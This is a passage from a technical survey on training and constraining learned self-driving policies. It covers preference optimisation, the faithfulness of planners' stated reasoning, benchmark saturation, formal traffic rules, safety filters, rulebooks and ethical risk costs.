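But the loss constrains only the two actions in the pair. Suppose training lowers full stops from 30% to 20% and rolling from 69% to 2%. Ignoring the sign must then rise from 1% to 78%. For a pair that favours the full stop, this policy's loss is 0.19, compared with 0.31 for the sensible policy, because rolling has fallen much further than stopping. This is an extreme case, but the loss does not rule it out. CSN, another method in the survey by Yang and colleagues, helps prevent this by adding a term that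 keeps the probability of recorded behaviour high.

If the judges always prefer the full stop, the loss keeps falling as the gap between it and the rolling stop widens. The best fit would then eliminate rolling stops completely, whatever $\beta$ is. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the judges are always right.

The quality of the preference pairs therefore matters a great deal. DriveDPO ranks trajectories by combining their similarity to human driving with a rule-based safety score, so a human-like but dangerous plan can rank below a safer one. VL-DPO uses a vision-language model to choose the better trajectory, which saves human effort but passes the model's mistakes on to the driving policy.

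TakeAD builds its preference pairs from moments when an expert took over from the policy. The expert's driving would be the preferred trajectory and the policy's plan the rejected one. As with DAgger, the data come from situations that the policy creates. A related method, TakeVLA, uses takeover data for reinforcement learning and reached a driving score of 89.7 on Bench2Drive, compared with 71.4 for TakeAD. The two use very different networks, so the gap is weak evidence about DPO.

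Takeovers are a biased sample of faults. A nervous supervisor may intervene when the plan is safe. A supervisor who rolls through stop signs probably won't take over when the car does the same, so the violation won't appear in any pair.

### Do the stated reasons drive the plan?

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models produce a short explanation along with each trajectory. According to *Training Cars to Reason*, Alpamayo-R1, also called Alpamayo 1, takes as input text commands, the car's recent motion and two seconds of video from four cameras. It outputs the reasoning and a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds.

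NVIDIA says that by August 2026 the Alpamayo family included Alpamayo 2 Super, which joins a 32-billion-parameter reasoning network to a 2-billion-parameter diffusion planner. NVIDIA refined the model with reinforcement learning. The company reports that on 1,434 difficult recorded samples, the closest of the model's six trajectories was on average 0.91 m from the human path. This figure overstates the accuracy of the path a car would actually drive, because the closest trajectory can only be identified afterwards, by comparison with the human path.

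A network of this size is poorly suited to a car's computer. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents larger models as a foundation for developing smaller models that can run onboard.

Yang and colleagues describe a reward for Alpamayo-R1 that depends partly on whether the model's explanation matches its action. If the explanation is that the car will stop for a red light but the trajectory continues at 40 km/h, the model receives less reward. This is meant to discourage correct actions with wrong reasons.

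However, training can also make the text and trajectory agree by changing the text. For example, "The junction is clear, so I will continue" agrees with a trajectory that runs a stop sign. The two can also match without either influencing the other, because both depend on the car's speed.

NVIDIA advertises the explanations as a way to make driving interpretable, which requires the plan to depend on them. Song and colleagues tested that dependence in other vision-language planners, where leaving out the reasoning had made little difference. They let a model write its explanation, replaced the stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene, and had the model generate the trajectory from there. Its closed-loop score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. Replacing the camera images with a contradictory scene gave a score of 92.3.

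They then mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent motion, so that a drift to the left looked like a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre reversed direction, but in every output they inspected, the text still gave reasons for the original direction. The model was extending the car's recent motion while describing the scene correctly.

The training text may partly explain this. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote it after receiving the human driver's future path, so each explanation justified a decision that was already known. The trajectories also cover only three seconds, over which continuing the current motion often works well.

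Refining the model with GRPO didn't repair the link between its reasoning and its actions, and the closed-loop score fell slightly, to 91.7. But the rewards covered position, speed and answer format, not whether the action agreed with the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't test Alpamayo's approach.

Swapping the explanations inside Alpamayo would test this by showing whether its trajectories change. Alpamayo-R1 also receives the car's recent motion, so it could use the same shortcut. Retraining it without the agreement reward would show what that reward contributes, but KE:SAI notes that NVIDIA has released the weights of Alpamayo 1 and not its training data or recipe.

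### When nearly everyone scores 90

Many of these methods are scored on NAVSIM, and their scores are now hard to tell apart. Yang and colleagues list results on the benchmark's first version for 21 refined planners, 19 of which score between 88.7 and 91.7. FocusDrive, at 91.1, is in the same range. Planners with neighbouring scores are often 0.1 points apart, while two runs of ZTRS that differed only in their random starting point were 0.2 points apart under the second version's formula.

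Even a large lead on NAVSIM may not carry over to closed-loop driving. EvaDrive has the highest NAVSIM score in the list, 94.9, but succeeded on only 40% of Bench2Drive's routes, while AutoVLA scored 89.1 and succeeded on 58%. Wang and colleagues compared eight other policies and found that the two benchmarks ranked them similarly, so NAVSIM can separate good planners from bad ones, but it is much less useful for choosing among planners whose scores differ by a point.

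Totals from different papers may not be comparable either. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both report scores for an older planner, TransFuser, under NAVSIM's second version. All nine component scores match, but the total is 76.7 in one paper and 84.0 in the other, presumably because they combine the components differently. So although Li and colleagues give the human driver 90.3, FocusDrive's 91.1 on the same version isn't evidence that it drives better than a person.

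Scores on the traffic-light component are even closer together. In Li and colleagues' results for the standard test, every planner scores at least 99.6 out of 100 on it, including a small network that receives only the car's own motion as input and cannot detect traffic lights.

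## Putting traffic rules into a learned policy

A high NAVSIM score is weak evidence that a policy stops at red lights. Developers who want better evidence have to write the requirement as a *formal rule*, precise enough for a computer to decide whether a trajectory breaks it. They can then use the rule to shape the policy's training, reject some of its actions or choose among them. Their choice affects what they can promise about the car's behaviour.

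### From a sentence of law to a margin in metres

German law requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. To make this a formula, an engineer has to define "far enough". Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, use the difference between two stopping distances:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}.$$

Here $v$ is the ego vehicle's speed, $t_d$ its reaction time and $b$ its hardest braking, while $v_f$ and $b_f$ are the speed and hardest braking of the vehicle in front. Suppose both drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the ego vehicle reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², and the vehicle in front brakes at 5 m/s². The safe distance is then 10 + 50 − 40 = 20 m.

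The rule also has to hold over time. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) combines measurable conditions with operators such as $\mathbf{G}$ ("always"), $\mathbf{F}$ ("eventually") and $\mathbf{O}$ ("once", at some earlier moment). With $d$ for the current gap, the safe-distance rule becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{vehicle ahead in lane} \rightarrow d - d_{\text{safe}} \ge 0\big).$$

STL also assigns each trajectory a margin, which researchers call *robustness*. For a condition of the form $x \ge 0$, the margin is simply $x$. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, because one bad moment breaks the rule, and "eventually" takes the largest. Suppose the gaps at three successive moments are 30, 22 and 18 m and the required distance stays at 20 m. The margins are 10, 2 and −2 m, so the margin of the whole trajectory is

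$$\min(30-20,\ 22-20,\ 18-20) = -2 \text{ m}.$$

The value is negative, so the trajectory breaks the rule, by 2 m at the worst moment. A yes-or-no check would treat gaps of 19.9 m and 2 m alike, giving a planner no basis for choosing the larger gap.

The minimum does not depend on how long a violation lasts, so gaps of 30, 18 and 18 m also give −2 m. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of measuring violations and recommended one that combines size and duration. When their planner counted only duration, the car drove off the road in a scene with an approaching ambulance and never returned to its lane.

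### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known formal rule for following distance is part of *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which the company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It assumes that the rear car might still be accelerating during its response time $\rho$. The minimum distance, as given in *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022), is

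$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $a$ is the rear car's greatest acceleration, $b_{\min}$ is the braking that the rear car commits to, and $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking expected of the front car. With the same numbers as before and $a = 2$ m/s², the required distance rises from 20 to 25.4 m. The 22 m gap now breaks the rule too, and the trajectory's margin falls to −7.4 m.

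RSS pairs the distance with a *proper response*. Once the gap falls below that distance, the rear car must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder after its response time. To prove that this prevents a rear-end collision, it is enough to check the gap at the start and once both cars have stopped, because the gap is smallest at one of those two moments. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other in one lane. In the second case, both cars share responsibility for avoiding a collision.

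According to *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), RSS aims to guarantee that a car won't cause an accident, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it won't be in one. If two cars collide, RSS assigns responsibility to the one that failed to make the proper response. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, explains that the proof excludes events for which the car would not be responsible, such as another driver's reckless cut-in or a comet.

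### Where the law resists a formula

The law does not specify whether 20 or 25.4 m is right. Other rules depend on words such as "reasonable", "sufficient" or "careless", and an engineer has to replace each of them with a number or a test. German law also forbids braking abruptly without reason. Lin and colleagues count braking as justified when the car is performing its own emergency manoeuvre. A court might accept other reasons, and it might reject an emergency stop caused by a poor prediction.

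Exceptions make the formulas longer. If another car cuts in and makes the gap too short, the ego vehicle isn't necessarily at fault. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) therefore allow it a fixed time to restore the distance, so checking the rule requires a record of recent cut-ins. Another German rule forbids driving faster than the traffic to the left, but allows driving slightly faster when that traffic is queuing, congested or slow. Huang and colleagues left out some of the exceptions because their data lacked the necessary road details. They also treated a no-overtaking sign as a requirement to stay in the rightmost lane, which is easier to check but stricter than a ban on overtaking.

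Ashton (2020), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, points out that many laws depend on a sequence of actions, on whether the driver caused an outcome, or on what the driver intended. The British offence of causing death by careless driving, for example, depends on both how someone drove and what resulted. A policy that receives only the current camera frame may therefore lack information it needs to act lawfully, even if that frame shows everything around the car.

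Rules can also conflict. If a van has stopped in the lane beside a solid line, the car can either wait behind it indefinitely or cross the line. Even if the formulas for making progress and staying in the lane are both correct, they don't determine which one the car should break.

Writing traffic rules in logic is slow. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) finds that researchers often start with a small part of the traffic code, such as motorway rules. *TR2MTL* (2024) uses language models to translate traffic rules into logic, because training a dedicated translator would require many example pairs that only logic experts can write. Someone still has to check that an automatic translation means the same as the law.

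### A rule in the reward

A developer can add to the reward the margin by which the car satisfies or violates a formal rule. A slight violation then scores better than a gross one, so the policy can learn gradually. However, if the rule requires a 20 m gap, a car 100 m behind the vehicle ahead has a margin of 80 m and is rewarded for the extra distance unless the designer caps the margin at zero. The reward also doesn't guarantee compliance, because the policy may still break the rule when doing so increases its total reward.

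Huang and colleagues used margins to help a car predict violations. In their example, a car approaches a no-overtaking sign while overtaking a long lorry. A planner with a two-second horizon detects no violation until the sign is two seconds away, when it may be too late to return to the right-hand lane.

In their system, a conventional planner generates two-second trajectories and discards those that would cause a collision or that the car couldn't physically drive. It then chooses among the rest using a critic's estimates of the return. The reward gave a weight of 10 to a rule's margin and 8 to progress towards the goal. The researchers trained three critics, one per rule, for 20,000 steps each. They used 100 scenes from recordings of German motorways, to which they added no-overtaking signs.

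In a scene with the sign at 300 m, a version without learning began to mark down the left-hand lane at 250 m. The critic began at about 230 m, and marked down the left-hand lane earlier than the right. Foresight would produce this pattern, but the critic's input included signs up to 100 m away and the other version's only up to 50 m, so the longer range could explain some of the 20 m gain. The critic for the safe-distance rule learned to predict its returns well, while predictions for the rule about faster traffic on the left remained unstable. The paper supports its claims with training curves and maps of the critic's estimates but reports no violation rates, so it doesn't show that the cars broke fewer rules.

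### A limit on average violations

*Constrained reinforcement learning* lets the designer set a limit on violations instead of guessing a penalty. If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return and $C(\pi)$ its expected number of violations per drive, training looks for

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d.$$

The usual method introduces a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda \ge 0$ and trains the policy to maximise

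$$J(\pi) - \lambda\big(C(\pi) - d\big).$$

After each batch of drives, the algorithm updates the multiplier with a step size $\kappa$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \kappa\,(C(\pi) - d)\big).$$

Suppose the limit is 0.01 red-light violations per drive, the policy commits 0.05, and $\kappa = 10$. The multiplier rises by 0.4, so each violation now deducts 0.4 more points. If violations later fall to 0.002 per drive, the multiplier drops by 0.08. The algorithm still penalises each violation, but it adjusts the penalty until the policy meets the limit.

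A limit on the average number of violations still allows a policy to break a rule every time in some situations. Suppose the limit is 0.01 violations per drive, each drive passes one red light, and on one drive in a hundred that light is at a junction where it stays red for several minutes. A policy that always runs the long light and stops at all the others meets the limit exactly. Training favours this policy because it uses the permitted violations where they save the most time, but people crossing at that junction then face a car that never stops for them.

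Setting the limit to zero doesn't fix this. A softmax policy's expected violations never quite reach zero, so the multiplier rises whenever a batch contains a violation, and eventually the policy may score best by staying parked. A finite batch also can't confirm that the violation rate is zero. Even after 1,000 independent drives without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

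The designer must also choose carefully what to average. The margins of 10, 2 and −2 m from the earlier example average 3.3 m, so a trajectory that breaks the rule could still satisfy a limit on the average margin, a mistake that counting violations avoids. At best, constrained training gives a policy whose violations average close to the limit on the simulated roads it trained on, and the same policy may exceed that limit in another town.

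### A filter on proposed actions

A *safety filter*, like the one in DriveIRL, checks each action the policy proposes before the car carries it out. Unlike a reward term, the filter can block an action no matter how highly the policy scores it.

SANDRA, Lin and colleagues' system, filters the output of a language model. The model receives a written description of the scene and proposes three ranked manoeuvres, each a pair of actions such as "accelerate, move to the right lane". SANDRA turns each pair into a temporal-logic formula and combines it with the formulas for the traffic rules. For each moment, it then computes the *reachable set*, which contains every state the car could be in without having hit anything or broken the combined formula.

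If the reachable set becomes empty, the manoeuvre is impossible under those conditions. For example, a car at 10 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 8.3 m to stop, so with a wall 8 m ahead and no room to steer, its reachable set becomes empty before it stops. The software takes the first proposal whose reachable set never becomes empty. If there is none, the car follows a fail-safe plan, such as braking to a standstill.

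In one German street scene, the car approached a junction at 7.7 m/s with the instruction "drive faster". The language model GPT-4o first suggested accelerating into the right-hand lane, but a vehicle blocked the way and the reachable set became empty after 2.4 seconds. Its second suggestion also led to a collision. The third, slowing down in the current lane, was safe, but it failed once the researchers added the traffic rules. The car was too close to the vehicle ahead to restore the legal distance without braking abruptly, so it made a fail-safe stop.

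The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took more than five seconds to answer. The filter is therefore fast enough for use in a car, but GPT-4o is too slow.

The argument for safety is inductive. The car starts with a fail-safe plan it has already checked. It takes a new action only if it can find another such plan to follow afterwards, and otherwise carries out the old one. It therefore always has a safe way out, as long as the assumptions hold. The reachable set alone wouldn't guarantee this. The software slightly overestimates the set, so an empty set rules out a manoeuvre, but a non-empty set doesn't prove that a drivable path exists.

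The argument holds only if the car perceives every relevant object and measures it accurately enough. If the filter requires a gap of 20 m and the sensors measure an 18 m gap as 22 m, the filter approves a violation. The filter also needs an accurate figure for the car's own braking. If worn tyres reduce braking in the earlier example from 4 to 3 m/s², the gap the car needs rises from 20 to 36.7 m, but a filter that still uses 4 m/s² accepts 20 m.

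The filter relies on other drivers staying within the behaviour it allows for. Lin and colleagues compared a prediction that assumes every vehicle keeps its current velocity with a *set-based* prediction, which covers all the positions a vehicle could reach within assumed physical and legal limits. A driver who exceeds those limits can still cause a crash.

Finally, the car needs to start with a safe plan. A filter that takes over after the policy has driven too close may have no safe plan to choose.

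### Do filters make cars too cautious?

A filter that prepares for the worst case may brake for dangers that rarely occur. Even the introduction to RSS warns that its proper responses can reduce comfort and fuel economy. Lin and colleagues provide some of the few measurements of this, comparing SANDRA on a simulated motorway with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without a formal filter. The table shows results for dense traffic on four lanes, with 30 six-second runs per version. Lawful steps are those, out of 30, in which the car did not collide and kept all three rules (safe distance, no unnecessary braking and the speed limit).

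| Version | Runs without collision | Lawful steps | Distance | Steps with fail-safe braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | 94.8 m | none available |
| Constant-velocity prediction | 73.3% | 10.9 | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 96.7% | 19.9 | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| Set-based prediction | 100% | 14.1 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

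The set-based filter prevented every collision and reduced the distance travelled only a little. It intervened in about 4% to 8% of steps across the study's three traffic settings. Adding the traffic rules raised the intervention rate to about 26% and cut the distance travelled by 16% to 25%. The objection therefore has some support, but mainly against filters that enforce traffic rules as well as preventing collisions.

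Lin and colleagues attribute much of the extra braking to the simulator, which usually started the car too close to the vehicle ahead. This is plausible, since the first few seconds make up much of a six-second run. Repeating the runs from legal following distances would show how much of the extra braking remains.

The last row also shows that, even with a filter containing the traffic rules, the car obeyed all three rules in only about 21 of 30 steps. This was partly because of the unsafe starts and partly because the car often braked unnecessarily.

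### Ranking rules by importance

When every option breaks some rule, a planner that ranks trajectories can still choose the least bad one, while a filter can only reject them all. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, describes the method used in the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy.

In a *rulebook*, each rule is a function $r(x)$ that measures how badly an outcome $x$ violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. The rules have an order of priority. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more, there is a more important rule that $x$ violates less. Suppose a van blocks the lane, and avoiding a collision ranks above not crossing a double line. The car may then cross the line if it would otherwise hit the van. It may cross just to save time only if making progress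 also ranks above not crossing the line.

Censi and colleagues recommend measuring how badly a rule is violated. If a rule scores 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above it, a car that has to exceed 45 km/h scores the same at 46 km/h as at 90. If the rule instead measures how long the car speeds and by how much, a smaller violation gets a better score.

A rulebook may leave some rules unranked so that manufacturers can decide their order. In one test, a car passing a stationary vehicle stayed in its lane and drove close to it when lane keeping ranked above clearance, but crossed the lane boundary to leave more room when the order was reversed.

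Another test borrowed an idea from RSS and gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding other collisions. Two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, making a crash unavoidable. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more time to slow down. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, and it was moving faster at impact than when it swerved.

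Halder and colleagues use a complete ranking, in which no two rules share a place. The planner compares trajectories in *lexicographic* order, starting with the most important rule and moving to the next only if they tie. With exact measurements, ties almost never happen. A trajectory with violations of 3.005 and 100 on two rules would beat one with 3.006 and 2, because its violation of the more important rule is 0.001 smaller. Halder and colleagues therefore sort violations into a limited number of levels, so that trivial differences count as ties.

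One of their examples is a broken-down vehicle that blocks the lane. Avoiding collisions comes first, then making progress, then staying in the lane.

| Trajectory | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass without returning, further along | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
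| Stay in the lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined score is 32 times the collision level, plus 4 times the progress level, plus the lane level. It is a weighted sum, like an ordinary reward, but its levels have upper limits. The progress level goes up to 6 and the level for leaving the lane up to 3. Together they add at most 27 points, less than the 32 for a collision, so no amount of progress can make up for a predicted collision.

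If a planner averaged these scores over uncertain outcomes, a 1% chance of a collision would add only 0.32 points, less than the smallest departure from the lane. The planner could then accept a small risk of collision to stay in its lane. Halder and colleagues avoid averaging by predicting a single outcome, in which every other vehicle keeps its current velocity. The ranking therefore doesn't account for the possibility that a vehicle suddenly turns.

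They tested the method with 12 ranked rules on 1,750 recorded and simulated traffic scenes. It took 0.38 seconds on average to find a plan. The standard method, which optimises one rule at a time, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenes. Where both succeeded, their plans were almost equally good. These results show that planning with a dozen ranked rules is becoming practical, although 0.38 seconds is still slow for a car in traffic. The results measure how well the planner minimises its own score, but not how often it drives lawfully.

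The car's behaviour depends on the order of the rules as well as their content. In the 12-rule list, staying in the lane ranks sixth and keeping to a schedule ranks last, so the car would wait behind a broken-down vehicle that it would pass in the smaller example. Staying in the lane also ranks just above giving way at junctions, which a traffic lawyer might question. Censi and colleagues argue that priorities affecting safety and liability should be set in national regulations after public debate, not by engineers alone. Their production cars used about 15 rules, and they estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals".

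A planner can use a ranking to choose among the trajectories a learned policy proposes, but this guarantees only the best of those candidates. If a cloned policy never proposes crossing the line to pass the van, the planner can't select that manoeuvre. Halder and colleagues also suggest that a safety operator or an automatic check should approve any deliberate violation, with a fail-safe manoeuvre as the alternative.

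### Written law and unwritten norms

A car can obey every written rule and still alarm other people, for example by accelerating hard towards a junction to get through before a car that has priority. Nobody has written down how briskly to pull away, but recordings of drivers contain that information. Rulebooks can include both hand-written and learned rules. Censi and colleagues write the most important rules by hand and learn some of the less important ones from data, such as how much clearance local drivers leave. They say that bad data then cannot compromise safety, but this is true only for dangers that the hand-written rules cover.

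Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, combine the two during reinforcement learning. Written rules determine which actions the car may take, and if the policy picks a forbidden one, the software substitutes the closest permitted action. A second component learns from recorded driving which speeds are normal. Departing from these is allowed, but it lowers the car's *reputation* $w$, a number between 0 and 1 that changes its reward $r$:

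$$r' = \begin{cases} w\,r & \text{if } r \ge 0,\\ (2-w)\,r & \text{if } r < 0.\end{cases}$$

In the driving test, the car's reputation drops to zero if its speed is 1 km/h or more outside the normal range. The car then earns almost no reward until it has behaved normally for a period set by the designer. Written rules therefore act as a filter, while breaking unwritten norms reduces the car's reward. In a small grid-world example, cutting across a lawn scored 86 points when reputation recovered within four steps, compared with 67 for walking round it. When recovery took ten steps, the shortcut scored −8.

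In the driving test, the car had to cross a junction and give way to a vehicle from the north. The simulated human drivers took 217 to 225 time steps to cross. The trained car took about 225 with both written rules and learned norms, 150 with written rules alone, and about 160 with learned norms alone. With only the written rules, it accelerated aggressively to avoid waiting. With only the learned norms, it accelerated like the humans but crossed without giving way. The researchers had switched off the simulator's safety rules and crash detection for that version, so nothing forced the car to stop.

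The combined version's speeds differed from the human range by 0.8 km/h on average. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two, but this does not show that they are the same. The match also occurred only when reputation took 45 steps to recover. When it recovered within 4 or 15 steps, the car finished too early, at around step 200.

The "human" recordings came from the simulator's own driving model, run with different top speeds and accelerations. The experiment therefore shows that the method can combine written rules with a pattern learned from data, but not that it can learn the norms of real drivers. Varys and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't distinguish considerate from inconsiderate driving if both are legal and appear in the recordings.

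## Putting ethical rules into a learned policy

Even a car that obeys every traffic law has to divide risk between people. If it moves left to give a cyclist more room, it lowers the cyclist's risk but raises the risk to its own passengers and to anyone coming the other way. The law limits this choice but rarely determines it. Much of the public debate, though, has been about a rarer situation, in which the car will hit someone whatever it does.

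### Roff's case against the trolley problem

In the *trolley problem*, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Writers on automated driving often replace the trolley with a car. In *The folly of trolleys*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, Roff (2018) argues that this is the wrong way to think about a car that learns.

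Roff starts from the fact that such a car makes a long series of choices with incomplete information, which she expects engineers to model as a POMDP. That description fits learned driving policies well, including those that keep no explicit belief. But a series of choices can still end in a dilemma. A car that passes the parked van too fast may reach a point where braking no longer helps and it can only steer. Its earlier choice of speed mattered more than the final swerve, which supports Roff's emphasis on the whole sequence.

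Classic trolley cases, by contrast, involve a single choice with known outcomes. But anyone can rewrite them with probabilities without removing the conflict between the people involved. Roff's contrast therefore shows that the usual cases are unrealistic, but not that cars never have to choose between people.

Roff then argues that a learner can't work out the right answer by itself, so engineers would have to stage such dilemmas hundreds or thousands of times and specify in advance which outcome is right. Simulators have since made the repetition easy, and reinforcement learning still needs someone to supply a score. But a policy can act in a dilemma without having trained on one. If nobody specifies an answer, the car acts on what it learned from ordinary driving.

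According to Roff, nobody can specify the answer, because philosophers have disagreed for over 2,000 years and ordinary intuitions are inconsistent. This disagreement doesn't extend to every case. Few people, for example, would want a car to hit a pedestrian to save a parked bicycle. Roff also argues that anyone who has settled on a moral theory no longer faces a dilemma, whether the theory forbids killing or counts lives. But a ban on killing doesn't always settle the choice, because every action open to a moving car may carry some risk of killing someone.

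Roff concludes that the moral choices lie in the objectives engineers give the car and in how they trade them off. She includes wider effects, such as whether delivery by automated car would reach poor neighbourhoods that lack supermarkets. Her conclusion about objectives seems right, and it doesn't depend on the claim that trolley cases are a distraction.

### Rewards that already choose between people

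The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes, defends trolley cases as a way to test a design. They isolate questions such as whether the number of victims matters and whether killing is worse than letting die. He adds that a car's designers have time to get the answer right, unlike a driver in an emergency, and so bear more responsibility for a bad outcome. If, as Roff believes, the moral choices lie in the objectives, a trolley case is one way to find out which choices an engineer has made.

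Any reward that penalises collisions divides risk among people, even if nobody intended it to. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) starts with an ordinary driving reward before adding any ethics. This reward gives −10 for hitting a vehicle, −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and −15 for leaving the road. All else being equal, a policy that maximises it chooses a 14% chance of hitting a car over a 10% chance of hitting a cyclist, and ranks hitting a pedestrian and driving off the road equally.

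Other designs contain similar choices. GIGAFLOW's collision penalty depends on the car's speed, not on whom it hits. Under Bench2Drive's multipliers, hitting two vehicles (0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36) counts as worse than hitting one pedestrian (0.50). Probably nobody meant these penalties as moral judgements. In Stanford CIS's *Morality, ethics of a self-driving car*, Patrick Lin says that some carmakers "simply deny that ethics is a real problem" while making ethical judgements all the time.

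In Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Will Teach Themselves to Save Lives*, he also distinguishes between ethics that programmers write in advance and ethics that a machine teaches itself, and calls only the first a deliberate decision. Reinforcement learning blurs this distinction, because someone set the −10 and the −15 even if they never pictured a particular crash. Behaviour cloning fits his second category better. But if engineers test what a cloned policy does in a dilemma and then leave it unchanged, they have also made a decision.

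### Risk as probability times harm

Researchers usually compare risks to different people by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do. In an invented example, a pedestrian has stepped into the road, and harm is scored from 0 (no injury) to 1 (death). If the car brakes in its lane, it has a 2% chance of hitting the pedestrian with a harm of 0.4, a risk of 0.008. If it swerves, the pedestrian is safe, but the car's occupant faces a 3% chance of a harm of 0.2 (a risk of 0.006) and a cyclist faces a 1% chance of a harm of 0.5 (a risk of 0.005).

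Minimising total risk means staying in lane, because swerving raises the total from 0.008 to 0.011. Swerving is better if the aim is to minimise the largest risk to any one person, which is then the occupant's 0.006 instead of the pedestrian's 0.008. Li and Okhrin's ethical cost combines average risk, inequality (the average difference in risk between two people) and the largest harm regardless of its probability. Their selfish alternative includes only the risk to the car itself.

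| What the cost measures | Stay | Swerve | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.0027 | 0.0037 | Stay |
| Inequality | 0.0053 | 0.0040 | Swerve |
| Largest individual risk | 0.008 | 0.006 | Swerve |
| Largest possible harm | 0.4 | 0.5 | Stay |
| Risk to the occupant | 0 | 0.006 | Stay |

With equal weights on average risk and inequality, swerving narrowly wins, scoring 0.0077 against 0.0080 for exposing the pedestrian alone (lower is better). But the inequality term oddly makes exposing all three people to a risk of 0.008 no worse than that, since it also scores 0.0080.

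Adding the largest possible harm with the same weight as the other two terms reverses the decision. This term is around a hundred times larger than the others because it leaves out probability, so equal weights don't give the principles equal influence.

### A policy trained on an ethical cost

Li and Okhrin used constrained reinforcement learning to limit this ethical cost instead of violations. They estimate harm from how much a collision would change each party's speed. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 m/s and the car's by about 0.6 m/s, so the collision is a much larger risk to the cyclist.

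The policy, EthicAR, chooses a target speed and a sideways position, and conventional software plans the path and steers the car along it. Because dangerous moments are rare, training replays them more often than uneventful ones. Li and Okhrin trained the policy on 1,300 recorded Waymo scenes and tested it on 75 others, using a simulator that gives it the exact positions of nearby road users. The table gives average risks at the strictest cost limit, 0.6.

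| Training | Risk to others | Risk to own car |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, no risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| EthicAR with selfish cost | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| EthicAR with ethical cost | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The ethical policy put the least risk on others, but the selfish cost produced about 90% of the same improvement, because a car that avoids crashes to protect itself also protects whoever it would have hit. Most of the gain therefore comes from penalising any risk at all. Only the final reduction, from 0.099 to 0.071, can come from counting other people, and the results for the two policies overlap heavily.

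Li and Okhrin conclude that consideration for others also makes the car itself safer. This held at cost limits of 0.6 and 0.75, but at the loosest limit, 1.0, the selfish policy put its own car at lower risk than the ethical policy did, 0.025 against 0.031. The comparison is also uneven, because training doesn't reward a selfish policy for reducing its cost further once it is below the limit. The ethical cost adds up more terms, so the same limit may require more caution.

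In one test scene, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with a queue in the opposite lane. The policy trained with the ordinary reward tried to squeeze past, while the ethical policy stayed behind, even though its cost function gives cyclists no special weight. Most people would call this considerate, but the experiment can't distinguish consideration from general caution. The main results also measure risk with the same formula that training penalised, so they show that the policy learned its cost function but can't justify that function.

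### Accepting more risk for others

Other drivers may judge a manoeuvre differently from the car that performs it. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The overtaking car has planned the manoeuvre and may classify the gap as safe, but the other driver has no warning.

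Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore calculate each risk twice, once from the car's point of view and once from the other road user's, taking into account how well that person can predict the car. They compared an egoistic planner that minimises only the first risk, an altruistic one that minimises only the second, and a collective one that minimises their average. All three also optimise for progress. They use conventional optimisation rather than a learned policy, but a learned policy could use the same objectives.

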